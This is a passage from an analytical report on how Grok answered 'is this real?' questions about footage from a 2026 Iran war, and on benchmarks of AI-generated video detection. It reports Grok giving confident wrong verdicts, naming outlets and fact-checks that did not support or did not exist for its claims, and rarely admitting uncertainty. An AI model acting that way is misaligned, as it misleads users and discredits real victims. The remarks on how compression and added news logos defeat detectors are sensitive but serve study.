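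Those accounts fit the definition well. Grok's answer about the same photograph fits less well, because Grok placed the Minab graves in Jakarta rather than calling the picture AI-generated. People passed off old photographs as new long before image generators existed, so a photograph like this one could have been denied in the same way in 1996. The answers about Peshawar, Kabul and the Skirball Fire are also claims about old footage. At most, they rely on the general knowledge that a lot of old material recirculates during wars.

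Netanyahu's café video is a closer match. On 16 March, Tasnim, a news agency run by the Revolutionary Guard, published an article saying that the video was fake, with a screenshot of an AI detector's result. Tasnim had an obvious interest in the rumour of Netanyahu's death. The many AI-generated war videos made its claim more plausible, and the AI-generated Farsi voice in the video on Netanyahu's own account may have too. Grok also called the café video a "deepfake" in its answers.

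The clearest example comes from Donald Trump, not a chatbot. In a Fox News interview on 14 July, he suggested that photographs of American munitions at the Minab school "are AI", and said he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened there. Zhang (2026) reported the remarks in *Trump Shrugs Off Minab Strike That Killed Over 100 Children*, for the news site Truthout. Trump had much to gain from doubt about the pictures because his forces were accused of killing more than a hundred children.

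The denial does not seem to have convinced those who examined the evidence. Samaneh Moafi of Forensic Architecture, a research group that reconstructs attacks from images, told Democracy Now! that footage of a second wave of strikes shows the outline of a Tomahawk, a missile that no party to the war except the United States has. In September, a Pentagon investigation found that outdated intelligence, old satellite images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting had contributed to the strike, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

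Alimardani and Rigot would reply that, to succeed, a denial only has to create a period of doubt, because the first wave of disbelief has already spread by the time somebody disproves it. This is plausible, and the months between the strike and the Pentagon's findings were such a period. But their evidence consists of cases in which people called real images fake. It does not measure how many others believed the accusations, or how many would have dismissed the images anyway.

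That second number could be large, because many people distrusted the Iranian government long before AI-generated video, and a photograph from its foreign minister would have met with disbelief then too. Alimardani and Rigot make a similar point about the war of June 2025, when the government had lied to Iranians so often that some doubted the strikes were killing civilians. AI gave people who were already suspicious a convenient reason to cite. It is unclear how many new doubters it created.

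Another of their examples better supports the link between fakes and denial. In April 2026, a pro-Israel commentator posted an AI-generated image of blood-soaked streets in Tehran, said to show the government's killing of protesters that January. The killings were real, and people inside Iran had taken risks to photograph traces of them. Fact-checkers exposed the image as fake, which gave the government an example to cite when it dismissed the genuine evidence.

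Grok's errors can make denial easier for people with a stake in dismissing real footage. Instead of just asserting that a video is old or fake and hoping to be believed, they can ask Grok and may get back a place, a date and a list of matching details. The errors are not themselves a liar's dividend, because Grok gains nothing from them, and nobody appears to have gained anything when it called the photograph of the Glasgow fire AI-generated.

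Some people in the footage could also respond more easily than others. Netanyahu could post another video, and Huckabee could correct Grok from his own account the same day. The families in Minab depended on strangers willing to spend an evening comparing trees and kerbs with a satellite image.

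## How does Grok reach an answer, and where does it go wrong?

To answer "@grok is this real?", Grok has to get nearly all its information from the post above, the rest of the thread, the video itself and search results, because the question doesn't identify the video or the claim about it. Any of these sources can introduce mistakes.

xAI has published only part of how this works. Its most detailed documentation is for developers who build Grok into their own software, and the bot that answers on X may have different tools and settings. The documentation is therefore a guide to what Grok can do, not a record of what it did under a particular video.

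### From the tag to the model

*Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues) collected 41,735 exchanges with Grok between August and November 2025. Each exchange had up to four posts: the one that opened the thread, the one the user was replying to, the user's post tagging Grok, and Grok's reply. If a user tags Grok far down an argument under a popular video and asks about "this", the word could mean the video, its caption or a claim that another user has just made. Grok answered about 62% of the posts that asked it to reply.

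xAI has not disclosed how much of a thread Grok receives. *X Search*, a page in xAI's developer documentation, describes a function that fetches a post with its parent posts and replies, so Grok can at least read the surrounding conversation. Grok also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from xAI that comes before anything a user writes.

*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026), a study of 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025, found that Grok's median reply time was under three minutes.

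### Which model answered in March 2026?

xAI was changing models just as the war began. Miller (2026), in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, reported for Fox News on 2 March that the first beta version of Grok 4.20 had started rolling out. The model catalogue Sim dates the developers' versions of Grok 4.20 to 10 March, and those of Grok 4.1 Fast to the previous November.

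Either model could have answered users on X in the first days of the war, or X could have split questions between them. Each model comes in two versions, one that writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers and one that does not. The company has not made public which model or version it used.

### Did Grok watch the videos?

The available evidence does not show whether Grok received a whole video, a few frames from it, the still image that X shows before playback, or only the text of the post.

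Musk announced on 23 January that Grok could analyse entire videos posted on X, according to the gadget reseller Cashify. On 5 March, the same day he told users to fact-check any post with Grok, he promoted the ability again, according to Basenor's *Grok Can Now Watch and Make Videos*. Both sources are commercial blogs, and neither describes a test of the tagged bot.

Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20*, however, lists only text and images as inputs to that model. A separate tool could explain the difference. Glama's *Advanced Usage*, a copy of xAI's developer documentation saved before the war, describes an optional tool for viewing videos that Grok finds while searching X. In the October 2026 version of the documentation, the tool is off unless a developer turns it on, and xAI charges for it in "image tokens", the units in which a model processes pictures.

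The billing suggests that software converts a video into still images before the model receives it, but xAI does not specify there how many images the software takes or whether it includes the sound. A later model, Grok 4.3, accepts video according to Azure's *Grok 4.3*, although the same page lists its inputs as text and images. Vercel's *Grok 4.3* gives a release date of 30 April, three weeks after the ceasefire, so the model could not have produced the March answers.

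The number of frames Grok receives limits which faults it can detect in a video. A ten-second clip at 30 frames a second has 300 frames. If a model receives one per second, it gets only 10 of them, and a building that collapses and stands intact again half a second later may look normal in all 10. The next section covers how well models detect such faults when they do have the frames.

Some of Grok's replies describe movement, but this doesn't prove that it analyzed the videos. It cited "unnatural lip sync" in Netanyahu's café video and natural walking in the one with Huckabee, neither of which a single still could show. But a language model can write those phrases without processing any movement, because they are common in writing about suspected deepfakes.

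Grok can misdescribe what a video shows, as it did during the war of June 2025. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, by DFRLab, a research group that studies online disinformation, examined Grok's replies about an AI-generated video of a ruined airport. Grok told users that text in the video read "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport". The only text was "Tel Aviv", in Arabic.

Asking Grok how it works does not help much. It told RTÉ that it checks images by "pattern recognition from training data, cross-references, and artifact spotting", but it produced that description the same way it produced its statements about Peshawar and Jakarta, and it has no special access to xAI's engineering. Its answers about itself can also come from the internet. In a July 2025 explanation quoted by the independent AI researcher Simon Willison, xAI said that Grok, when asked for its surname, had searched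 the internet and picked up a viral meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler".

### Searching for a picture with words

After reading the post, Grok may search X or the web. xAI documents an X search tool that can search by keyword, search by meaning, find users, and fetch a thread. The model selects which of these functions to run and how often. xAI's *Web Search* describes a similar tool for the wider internet, with an option to view images on the pages it finds.

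Neither page lists reverse image search, which was the journalist Nilo Tabrizy's first step in checking the Minab video. If the bot on X has only the documented tools, it has to describe a video in words and then search for pages that match the description.

That step loses a lot of detail. "Flames along a road with cars on it" could describe either the burning canals in Tehran or the Skirball Fire. Thousands of pages cover a famous event from 2017, but there may be none yet about a fire that started an hour ago. This would explain why so many of Grok's wrong answers named heavily reported events, such as the attacks on schools in Peshawar and Kabul. This is an inference, because the searches behind those replies are not public and Grok may have produced the names from its training data without searching.

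### A true report and a false video

Grok can also find accurate reports in a search and still give a wrong answer. During the war of June 2025, people shared an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing after a supposed Iranian strike on Tel Aviv. DFRLab found that Grok said in several replies that the video appeared to be real, based on current reporting from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Those reports covered the strikes but not the video.

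Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the error easy to see. The odds that a video is genuine, after someone reads the news, are the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio:

*how likely the news reports are if the video is genuine ÷ how likely they are if it is fake*

Reports of strikes on Tel Aviv are weak evidence that the video is genuine. If somebody generated it that morning, the reports probably gave them the idea. The probability of finding such reports is close to 1 whether the video is real or fake, so the likelihood ratio is also close to 1 and the odds that it is real hardly change. A report that identifies who filmed the video and from which balcony is much better evidence, because it would be unlikely to exist if the video were fake.

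A lack of reports can mislead Grok in the opposite direction. When it placed the Minab video in Peshawar, it added that no strike on an Iranian school had taken place. On the day of an attack, a search may find little only because reporters have not covered it yet. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, said in its June 2025 audit of 11 chatbots that during fast-moving events, false claims spread widely and get into chatbots' answers before accurate reporting is available (NewsGuard, 2025).

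Searching becomes much more useful once somebody has checked a clip and published the result. ASL19 counted 560 mentions of its service Factnameh, in 17 languages, in Grok's replies up to the ceasefire on 8 April. The daily count rose from three on the eve of the war to 147 on the first day and 214 on the second. Many of the replies were about the school in Minab, and Factnameh had begun tracing footage of it within hours.

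These figures count mentions, not correct answers, and Grok's replies to other users at about the same time attributed the Minab footage to Pakistan or Afghanistan. Grok can also miss a published fact-check. One reason is that some fact-checking organisations block the automated programs that AI companies use to read websites. In a global survey cited by ASL19, 14.6% of these organisations blocked such programs, and another 22.6% did not know whether they did.

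### When the search finds the rumour

When Grok searches X for information about a viral post, the most popular results may repeat the claim that the user wants to check. xAI's keyword search can sort results by "Top" or "Latest", but neither order is likely to put a careful correction first in the early hours of a false rumour.

The Minab answers may be an example. According to RTÉ, the Catalan broadcaster 3Cat reported that Grok's claim about Kabul seemed to reflect misinformation already circulating on X. The rumour matches Grok's answer, but that does not prove Grok got the claim from X. Grok could have made the same mistake independently, or some of the people spreading the rumour could have got it from Grok.

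Grok's sources are easier to trace in an example from October 2025. Grok told users that an aerial shot on the American news channel MSNBC was from 2017, citing multiple fact-checks and a Community Note. The shot was new. The fact-checks did not exist, and the note was only one contributor's proposal, which others had not approved, according to ThatsNonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”*. Politicians including Senator Ted Cruz then accused MSNBC of lying. Cruz later deleted his post.

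Grok can also pick up correct information this way. A correct Community Note eventually appeared under the airport video in June 2025, and Grok began citing it within about a minute. DFRLab counted 67 replies in which Grok used the note to explain that the video was fake, though it still told some users that the video looked real.

Grok's access to X can therefore make its answers better or worse, depending on what people have posted there. When Grok repeats a rumour from X, its answer is not independent confirmation, and people who post that answer on X add copies of the rumour that Grok may find in later searches.

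### The wording and language of the question

Alex Mahadevan of MediaWise told Factnameh that Grok guesses what an image shows partly from the words in the question, rather than examining it as a human investigator would. The same picture can therefore get different answers in different languages. He thought questions such as "Is this real?" push the model to guess beyond what is visible.

This fits how a multimodal model, which takes in pictures and text, produces an answer. The model predicts a reply that goes with both, and the text has more influence when the picture is dark or blurry. When a user asks only "is this real?", most of the useful text is in the caption of the post above. The Turkish caption that placed the Glasgow fire in Tel Aviv is a likely example, because Grok accepted the location and then added a claim about falling missile debris.

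The caption does not always win, however. Captions and Persian signs both placed the canal fire in Tehran, and Grok still chose Los Angeles.

Factnameh compared Grok's behaviour with the results of *How five AI models source Iran-related information in Persian* (2026), an audit it had carried out with a research partner, Gazzetta. The researchers tested versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral before the war. They asked about six political topics, including the protests and the nuclear programme, and worded the prompt for each topic in six ways. One version used the Iranian state's vocabulary and another used the opposition's. This gave 36 prompts in Persian, and the researchers added 12 in English for comparison.

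A study of five AI models found that ChatGPT and Claude tended to treat a loaded premise as a claim to evaluate. The other three often adopted the prompt's wording and built the answer around it, which the researchers called "mirroring". Grok was not among the five models, and none of the questions was about whether a video was real. Factnameh inferred from a few wartime examples that Grok followed "this same pattern".

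The audit also had a flaw, which Gazzetta later discovered and disclosed. The researchers had run their questions through a service that, for DeepSeek and Mistral, substituted an outside search index called Exa without notice. Some of what they had attributed to the models came from the index. They withdrew the original publication and ran a new version on 14 August, reported in Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer*.

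The new audit covered seven models, including Grok 4.6. Five of them used their own search tools in one set of tests, and all seven used Exa in another. The models answered every prompt twice in each set, producing 1,152 answers in total. Another AI model scored each answer from 0 to 3 without knowing which system had written it. A score of 1 meant the answer aligned with the Iranian state's account, 2 meant it was balanced, and 3 meant it was critical of that account.

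Wording affected every model's scores. When the models used their own search tools, average scores for opposition and state wording differed by 0.67 points for Claude and 1.08 for Kimi, a Chinese model, the smallest and largest gaps, with Grok in between. With Exa, the gap grew for almost all the models and reached 1.5 points for three. Gazzetta's explanation is that prompts in the state's vocabulary lead the models to retrieve sources that use the same vocabulary, and their answers reflect those sources. These results support Factnameh's point better than the original audit does because they include Grok, but they still concern written political questions and a version of Grok released after the March answers.

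Gazzetta also found that questions phrased as "is it true that..." led to more balanced answers than questions that took a side. This is compatible with Mahadevan's warning about "Is this real?". A user who asks a neutral question avoids pushing Grok towards one political account, but is still asking for a verdict that the picture alone may not support.

Language can affect whether a chatbot searches before answering. Gemini ran a search for 21% of the Persian prompts and 54% of the same prompts in English, and otherwise answered from its training data. Gazzetta does not report equivalent figures for Grok. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, collected 800 answers from four chatbots, including Grok, to prompts related to antisemitism. It found every chatbot's Persian answers less complete and less well grounded in facts than its English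 ones. English answers were also more likely to contain citations.

Grok called the video of missiles falling like rain an Iranian attack when asked in English and footage linked to Gaza when asked in Arabic. The Arabic question may have led to different search results, or the model may associate missile videos with different wars in different languages. There may be other explanations, and no public evidence shows which is correct.

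### Why two people get different answers

Grok can give opposite replies to identical questions. In June 2025, users tagged it 353 times under the video of the ruined airport, and it answered 312 times. DFRLab found that Grok both confirmed and denied that strikes had damaged the airport, sometimes within the same minute. Grok accepted the video as showing damage at Tel Aviv's airport in 31% of its replies before the Community Note appeared.

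Part of the reason is chance. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software usually picks at random among the likely ones instead of always taking the top one. Suppose the probabilities for the verdict are 60% for "yes" and 40% for "no". Two users who ask the same question will then get opposite answers 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The model writes the rest of each answer to fit the verdict it has already given, so both users also get reasons, but neither learns how close the two probabilities were.

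Search results also vary. When Gazzetta ran identical prompts twice, between 4% and 21% of the answers got a different score the second time, depending on the model and the search tool. The websites cited in the two runs overlapped by 13% to 31% when models used their own search, and by 78% to 88% when they used the fixed index. A live search during a war would probably vary more, because new posts arrive every second.

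The thread is a third source of variation, and it can make an error persist. Once Grok has replied that a video is from Los Angeles, that reply is part of the conversation the next time someone in the thread asks. Grok may then use its own mistake as background information, which would bias later answers towards it. This may be why Grok kept placing the canal fire in Los Angeles after users had posted footage of the 2017 fire for comparison.

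There is good evidence that earlier posts in a thread can influence Grok. After Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, an explanation posted from its account attributed this to several lines in the system prompt. Among other things, those lines made Grok "prioritize adhering to prior posts in the thread", according to the text Willison quotes. That incident involved users' hateful posts, not Grok's own factual errors, and the instructions may have changed since. But a model that reads a thread can follow what is in it without being told to.

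Grok also changes its answers when users object, so anchoring doesn't explain all of its errors. In March it told users that a video of a missile hitting a building showed a daytime firework display in Valencia. After they challenged this, it said the footage showed a building collapse in the Lebanese city of Tyre that same month. Particle.news' *X’s Grok Mislabels War Video as Valencia Fireworks Before Backtracking* reports that the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* matched the video to an Israeli strike on Beirut in November 2024. The users were right to object, but they only told Grok that its first answer was wrong, and its second answer was wrong too.

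### Sources that don't support the answer

Grok's second answer about the Beirut video was that geolocation placed the footage in Tyre and that CNN and Euronews had verified it. The footage was from Beirut, so no sound geolocation could have placed it in Tyre.

A language model can write the name of a news outlet because those words are likely to come next. "Verified by CNN" often follows claims about war footage, so the model is likely to write it there. Some of Grok's citations come from pages it has retrieved, some point to real pages that do not support the claim, like the NBC News report on Peshawar, and others may refer to nothing at all, but they all look the same in a reply.

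Developers can tell some of these apart. When they use Grok's X search through their own software, the output includes each search, according to xAI. Someone reading a short reply on X normally has no such record and has to look for the source themselves.

Grok's answers often name no source. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check? True!*, collected requests for fact-checks from January and February 2026, just before the war. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no evidence. An AI model classified the answers, and only about 5% of the requests were about whether an image or video was authentic, so the proportions for war footage could be different. Still, the results suggest that a typical Grok answer gave readers very little they could check.

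### Why guess at all?

In almost every case where Grok was wrong, "I can't tell from this" would have been a better answer. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, argues in a publication cited by RTÉ that language models rarely give this answer because their training rewards guessing more than admitting ignorance.

Suppose a model is scored like a student in an exam without negative marking, with one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If it has a 20% chance of correctly guessing where a video comes from, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and abstaining earns none. A model that learns from scores like these will learn to guess, even when it is unlikely to be right.

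A penalty for wrong answers can make guessing worse than not answering. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *c* points, and the chance of being right is *p*, a guess earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. This is above zero, the score for not answering, only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). Guessing therefore raises the model's expected score only if it is more than 50% sure with a one-point penalty, or more than 75% sure with a three-point penalty. A high penalty seems appropriate for war footage, because one confident mistake can discredit a real victim.

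The argument applies to language models in general. xAI's scoring methods are not public, so their having this effect on Grok is an inference. It is consistent with Wack and Warren's finding that Grok declined to give a verdict on only 2.1% of the posts it answered.

But Grok can decline to judge a claim, so its failure to do so in March was not a fixed limit of the technology. In June 2025, a post with more than four million views claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. DFRLab examined over 170 of Grok's replies, and in all of them Grok said it could not verify this. The difference may be that a claim about a secret agent sounds impossible to confirm, while a question about a video seems to call for an answer.

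### Did xAI tell Grok to distrust the news?

RTÉ suggested that another cause was xAI's instruction to distrust mainstream media, which made Grok sceptical of the outlets most likely to have accurate reports.

xAI did give Grok instructions of this kind in 2025. When the company first published its prompts that May, the one for the tagged bot told Grok, "You are extremely skeptical", according to techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. A prompt for Grok 4, which *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces, contains the line "Assume subjective viewpoints sourced from media are biased."

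That line is narrower than RTÉ's summary. It applies to viewpoints, not to factual reports such as "a missile hit a school in Minab". Grok's preceding instruction was to look for sources representing all parties. A model might still apply the line to factual reports, since language models do not reliably distinguish opinion from reporting.

A third instruction sounds closer to RTÉ's description. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) records that the published template for X's "Explain this post" feature calls for insights "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". But Grok follows the template when a user requests an explanation through that feature, not when someone tags @grok in a reply.

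The tagged bot's instructions in March 2026 have not been established. xAI, now listed as SpaceXAI on the code-sharing site GitHub, publishes prompts there that it says cover the bot, but even a file with the right date might be incomplete. In July 2025, Willison found that a line the company blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts had never appeared in the published prompts, which staff were updating by hand.

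Grok's wrong answers are weak evidence that it distrusts the press. It cited NBC News for Peshawar; the BBC, Al Jazeera and AP for the canal fire; and CNN and Euronews for Tyre. It used these outlets' reputations to support claims they had not made. A model with strict instructions to ignore the press would have had less reason to name them, although a model can name an outlet without relying on its reporting.

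The instruction may have made some answers worse, but most of the documented errors would occur without it, because Grok confuses an event with the clip said to show it, searches only text, and guesses. xAI could test this by asking Grok about the same videos with and without the instruction in its prompt. The company ran similar experiments in July 2025 to find the instructions behind Grok's antisemitic posts.

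## Can an AI model tell a generated video by looking at it?

AI models cannot reliably tell a generated video by looking at it, according to tests published up to November 2026. In a large test built on footage of wars, disasters and other crises, the best of ten general AI models correctly identified 54% of the generated clips and 72% of the real ones. Grok was not among the ten. In a smaller test from January 2026, Grok missed nearly all the generated videos that had no visible watermark.

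Most of these tests isolate one part of what Grok does on X. The model receives only a video, or frames from it, with no caption, thread or search results, and has to judge whether the video is generated.

### What a generated video can give away

A camera records light from real objects, so the shadows, reflections and collisions in its footage follow the laws of physics. A video generator produces pixels that resemble its training videos, which doesn't guarantee that the result follows those laws. Skin or concrete may look too smooth, a shadow may point the wrong way, a car may change shape as it passes behind a pole, or the sound of an impact may not match what is on screen.

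*GenVideoLens* (2026), by Zou, Li and colleagues, sorts the faults in generated videos into 15 kinds. Seven people marked the faults in 400 convincing generated videos, and the test measured how well 11 AI models found the same faults. The score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses faults or reports ones that the people did not mark. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.67 on unnatural textures and 0.68 on inconsistencies between frames, but only 0.19 on lighting and shadows and 0.11 on reflections. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a similar pattern. Each model received only eight frames per video, but that doesn't explain the low scores on shadows.

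Models can also miss faults that are obvious to people. *VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on close-up videos of actions such as cutting and tapping, which people watch for their soothing sounds. In one generated video, a tomato keeps its shape after a knife has sliced it. In another, the knife goes into the hand holding the fruit. People spotted these faults immediately, but the models did not detect them reliably.

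A model that can describe a video in detail may still be unable to tell whether it was generated, because a description such as "a knife slices a tomato" can fit both the real video and the fake one. Generators learn to produce videos that fit such descriptions, so a convincing fake differs from a real clip mainly in details that the descriptions leave out. Training a model to name the objects and events in a scene does little to teach it those details.

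*Verus-Insight* (2026) adds that a correct verdict does not show that the reasons given for it are sound. Grok correctly called the Huckabee video real, but the visual details it listed may not be good evidence for that verdict.

### Detectors trained for the job

A trained detector is built only to distinguish real videos from generated ones. It learns statistical patterns that separate the two from thousands of labelled clips, and it usually produces a score without an explanation. Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT are general models trained on a wide range of text and images, and they give a verdict when a user asks for one. Some researchers combine the approaches by fine-tuning a general model, which means training it further on labelled videos.

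The main weakness of trained detectors is that they may learn the traits of particular generators. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (Ma, Xue and colleagues, January 2026) introduced AIGVDBench, a test of 33 detectors on videos from 31 generators. The researchers trained the specialised detectors on videos from one generator, Open-Sora. One of these detectors, X3D, separated Open-Sora's videos from real ones perfectly but scored 64% on videos from another generator, Wan 2.1. The score is the chance that the detector rates a random generated clip as more likely to be fake than a random real one, so guessing gives 50%.

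*VideoVeritas* (February 2026) reports a similar result. The detector DeMamba correctly classified 87.6% of clips from familiar generators, but only about 41% to 62% of clips from many newer ones. This matters in a war because people can make fakes with newly released generators.

Some trained detectors did much better than general models. In AIGVDBench, the best detector, Effort, averaged 94% on videos from 11 generators it had not trained on, while most of the general models were close to 50%. However, Ma and colleagues left out Sora 2 and Veo 3, which were among the most advanced generators at the time.

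### RA-Bench, a test on crisis footage

The test closest to the problem in Iran is RA-Bench, which Liang, Ma and colleagues describe in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (August 2026). It contains 1,830 real clips in ten categories, including war, natural disasters and public safety. The researchers gave nine video generators the first frame of each clip and a written description of the scene. The generators produced 16,056 fakes, slightly fewer than the maximum because some companies' safety filters refused requests.

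Each fake begins with a real picture of a crisis and continues with events that never happened. Someone could fake war footage the same way, by animating a news photograph. The researchers removed the sound and saved all the clips in the same format, so that a detector could not use the format to tell real clips from fake ones.

About 90% of the clips in RA-Bench are fake, so a checker could be right about 90% of the time by calling everything fake. To avoid rewarding this, RA-Bench uses *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of fake clips labeled fake and the share of real clips labeled real. A checker that calls everything fake gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, which averages to 50%, the same as guessing.

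They tested ten general models: eight versions of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, plus Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5. Each model received 16 small still frames per clip. They tested the commercial models in June and July 2026. The table shows results for three of the general models, two fine-tuned models (Skyra-RL and BusterX++) and human reviewers.

| Checker | Fakes caught | Real clips passed | Balanced accuracy |
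|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 60% | 72% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 54% | 72% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 18% | 92% | 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 99% | 52% |
| Skyra-RL, frames labelled with times | 55% | 84% | 70% |
| Skyra-RL, frames labelled with numbers | 61% | 50% | 55% |
| BusterX++ | 6% | 94% | 50% |

Gemini was the best general model, at 63.4%. Its score ranged from 74.5% on fakes made with LTX to 54.3% on those made with Seedance 2.0. An average over nine generators would therefore predict its performance poorly in a week when most fakes came from one of them.

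GPT-5.5 called almost every clip real. When the researchers asked it to rate clips from 0 to 100 instead, it tended to rate the fakes slightly higher than the real clips they came from. So its ratings contained some useful information about which clips were fake, but its verdicts reflected almost none of it.

For some models, the wording of the request mattered more than the video. The smallest Qwen model labelled 20% of the fakes as fake when asked for a simple verdict, and 98% when asked to rate five aspects of the clip first. But with the second prompt it also called nearly all the real clips fake, so it had not become better at the task.

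The five ratings also give some evidence about explanations. The researchers asked for separate scores for texture, structure, lighting, changes over time and motion. Gemini gave all five the same score in 55% of its complete answers. It may have formed one overall impression and repeated it under each heading.

Skyra-RL has the highest score in the table, but much of it came from the timestamps the model normally receives with each frame rather than from the pictures. In its training data, 53% of generated clips ended at exactly 5.00 seconds, compared with 4% of real ones. When the researchers replaced the timestamps with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged, balanced accuracy fell from 69.5% to 54.9%.

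Seven trained detectors did no better. In earlier published tests, they had scored between 68% and 99% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. On RA-Bench, they averaged between 44% and 57% on that measure, depending on the video generator. When set to wrongly flag 5% of real clips, they caught on average less than 8% of the fakes from any generator.

The clips in RA-Bench may be harder to detect than the average fake on X, at least for fine-tuned models. These models caught 71% of clips that the Wan2.2 generator made from text alone, 43% when it started from a real first frame, and 28% when it also had the real last frame. The Tel Aviv clip whose caption read like a prompt may have been made from text alone. But the trained detectors did worse on clips made from text than on clips with a real first frame, so such fakes would not be easier for every kind of checker to catch.

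### Could people tell?

Twenty student reviewers judged the RA-Bench clips without knowing their source. They could replay each clip and answer "real", "generated" or "uncertain". They correctly labelled 60% of the fakes and 72% of the real clips, and mistook 23% of the real clips for fakes. "Uncertain" answers count as wrong in both accuracy figures.

The reviewers did only slightly better than Gemini, even though they had the whole video and Gemini had 16 frames. Their results varied widely, with one reviewer catching 19% of the fakes they saw and another catching 88%. As a group, they found Seedance 2.0's clips the hardest to detect, recognising 41% of them as generated.

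Three reviewers judged each clip, and 1,080 fakes fooled all three. Two more people then checked those, and 633 fooled both. If all the fakes were equally convincing and the reviewers judged independently, only about 70 would have fooled all five people. So most of the 633 were probably much more convincing than the other fakes.

These clips were also harder for Gemini. It caught 34% of them, versus 50% of comparison clips from the same mix of generators. It still accepted about 75% of the matching real clips as real. So when a user asks an AI model for a second opinion because a fake looks convincing, the model is more likely to miss it.

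How well people recognise generated videos depends on the material. In *VideoASMR-Bench* (December 2025), people were right 87.5% of the time, while the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, was right 70.6% of the time. Those videos show simple actions in close-up, and people could hear any sound they included. In *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, September 2026), which used videos of a person speaking to an audience or camera, people caught only 52.6% of the generated videos and recognised 76% of the real ones.

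### What happens when people repost a clip

A war video on X has often passed through several other apps first. Each one may compress the file again, discarding fine detail that contains some of the traces a generator leaves. People may also shrink the picture, record it from another screen or add a logo.

Liang and colleagues simulated this with 150 real clips and 1,350 matching fakes. They compressed each clip twice, halved its width and height, reduced it to eight frames a second and added a made-up news badge. They then ran the trained detectors and fine-tuned models on the altered clips.

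The fine-tuned models caught an average of 46% of the original fakes, 30% after compression alone, and 1.4% after all four changes. They still gave answers, but called nearly everything real. The trained detectors were already close to chance and got slightly worse on average.

Adding the news badge to the compressed clips cut the share of fakes caught from 30% to 14%, although the scene was the same. This is the most worrying part of the result for war footage. Anyone can put a broadcaster's logo on a video, so a model that treats a logo as a sign of authenticity is easy to fool.

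The researchers reported these losses for the detectors and fine-tuned models, not for Gemini or GPT-5.5. A general model might lose less because it relies less on fine detail, or a news logo might mislead it even more.

### The one test that included Grok

Five weeks before the war, NewsGuard, which rates news sites, tested Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini on generated videos. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) describes how NewsGuard's analysts used OpenAI's Sora to make 20 videos that supported false claims. The analysts removed Sora's visible watermark, uploaded each video to the three chatbots, and asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated", which gave 40 answers per chatbot.

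Without a watermark, Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-generated in 38 of 40 answers, ChatGPT in 37 and Gemini in 31. With the watermark left in place, Grok still failed 30% of the time, ChatGPT 7.5% and Gemini never. Grok described one watermarked video as a segment from "Sora News", an outlet that does not exist. It apparently read the logo but did not identify it as the mark of an AI video generator.

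The test results fit what journalists saw in March, but the test has several limits. It used only twenty videos, and two questions about the same video do not give independent results. NewsGuard also counted refusals to answer as failures, although refusing would have been the most honest response to some videos. NewsGuard does not say which model versions it tested. The Decoder presumed that the version of Grok was Grok 4, so a different model may have been answering users by the time of the war. The analysts also uploaded videos directly, whereas users on X tagged Grok under a post.

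The most important limit is that there were no real videos in the test, so nobody can calculate Grok's balanced accuracy from it.

In NewsGuard's tests, Grok told users only 13% of the time that it could not detect AI-generated content. The other two chatbots, Gemini and ChatGPT, did so 10% and 2.5% of the time. An OpenAI spokesperson told NewsGuard that ChatGPT "does not have the ability to determine whether content is AI-generated", yet it gave many confident answers.

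### Newer models and models that can search

Newer results do not yet show a clear improvement. *MOZAIC* (November 2026) tests whether models can tell which part of a video is fake, the picture or the sound. In one of its comparisons, Gemini 3.8 Flash was right about the picture 57.8% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 56.4%. Both were close to 50% on the sound. These are not balanced accuracies. Always answering "real" scored 33% on the picture, so always answering "fake" would have scored about 67%, more than either model.

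*WeVisForensics* (2026), also from November, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro caught between 87.5% and 99.6% of the fakes in several other sets of generated videos, compared with 54% in RA-Bench. The clips were different, and the instructions may have been too. A high catch rate also means little unless we know how often the model labels real clips as fake.

None of these tests includes Gemini 4, so how well it detects generated video is unknown. Better models may catch more generated videos, but better generators may make videos that are harder to catch, so a score from July 2026 is out of date as soon as either changes.

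Grok can also search, which most of the tests above do not allow. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, let nine models search the web for related videos and compare frames. The researchers had made 222 misleading videos, some by editing real footage and others by adding AI-generated material. They kept only videos that Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had failed to identify as misleading by looking at them.

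In June 2026, the best model, GPT-5.5, found 99% of the false points in videos that combined footage from different sources to exaggerate or play down a real event. It found only 17% when the researchers had inserted a generated scene. Search works well for edited footage because the model can compare it with the original, but a generated scene has no original. The model may find real footage from before and after the scene, but it still has to work out that the scene came from a generator and not from another video.

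### How often is a "fake" verdict right?

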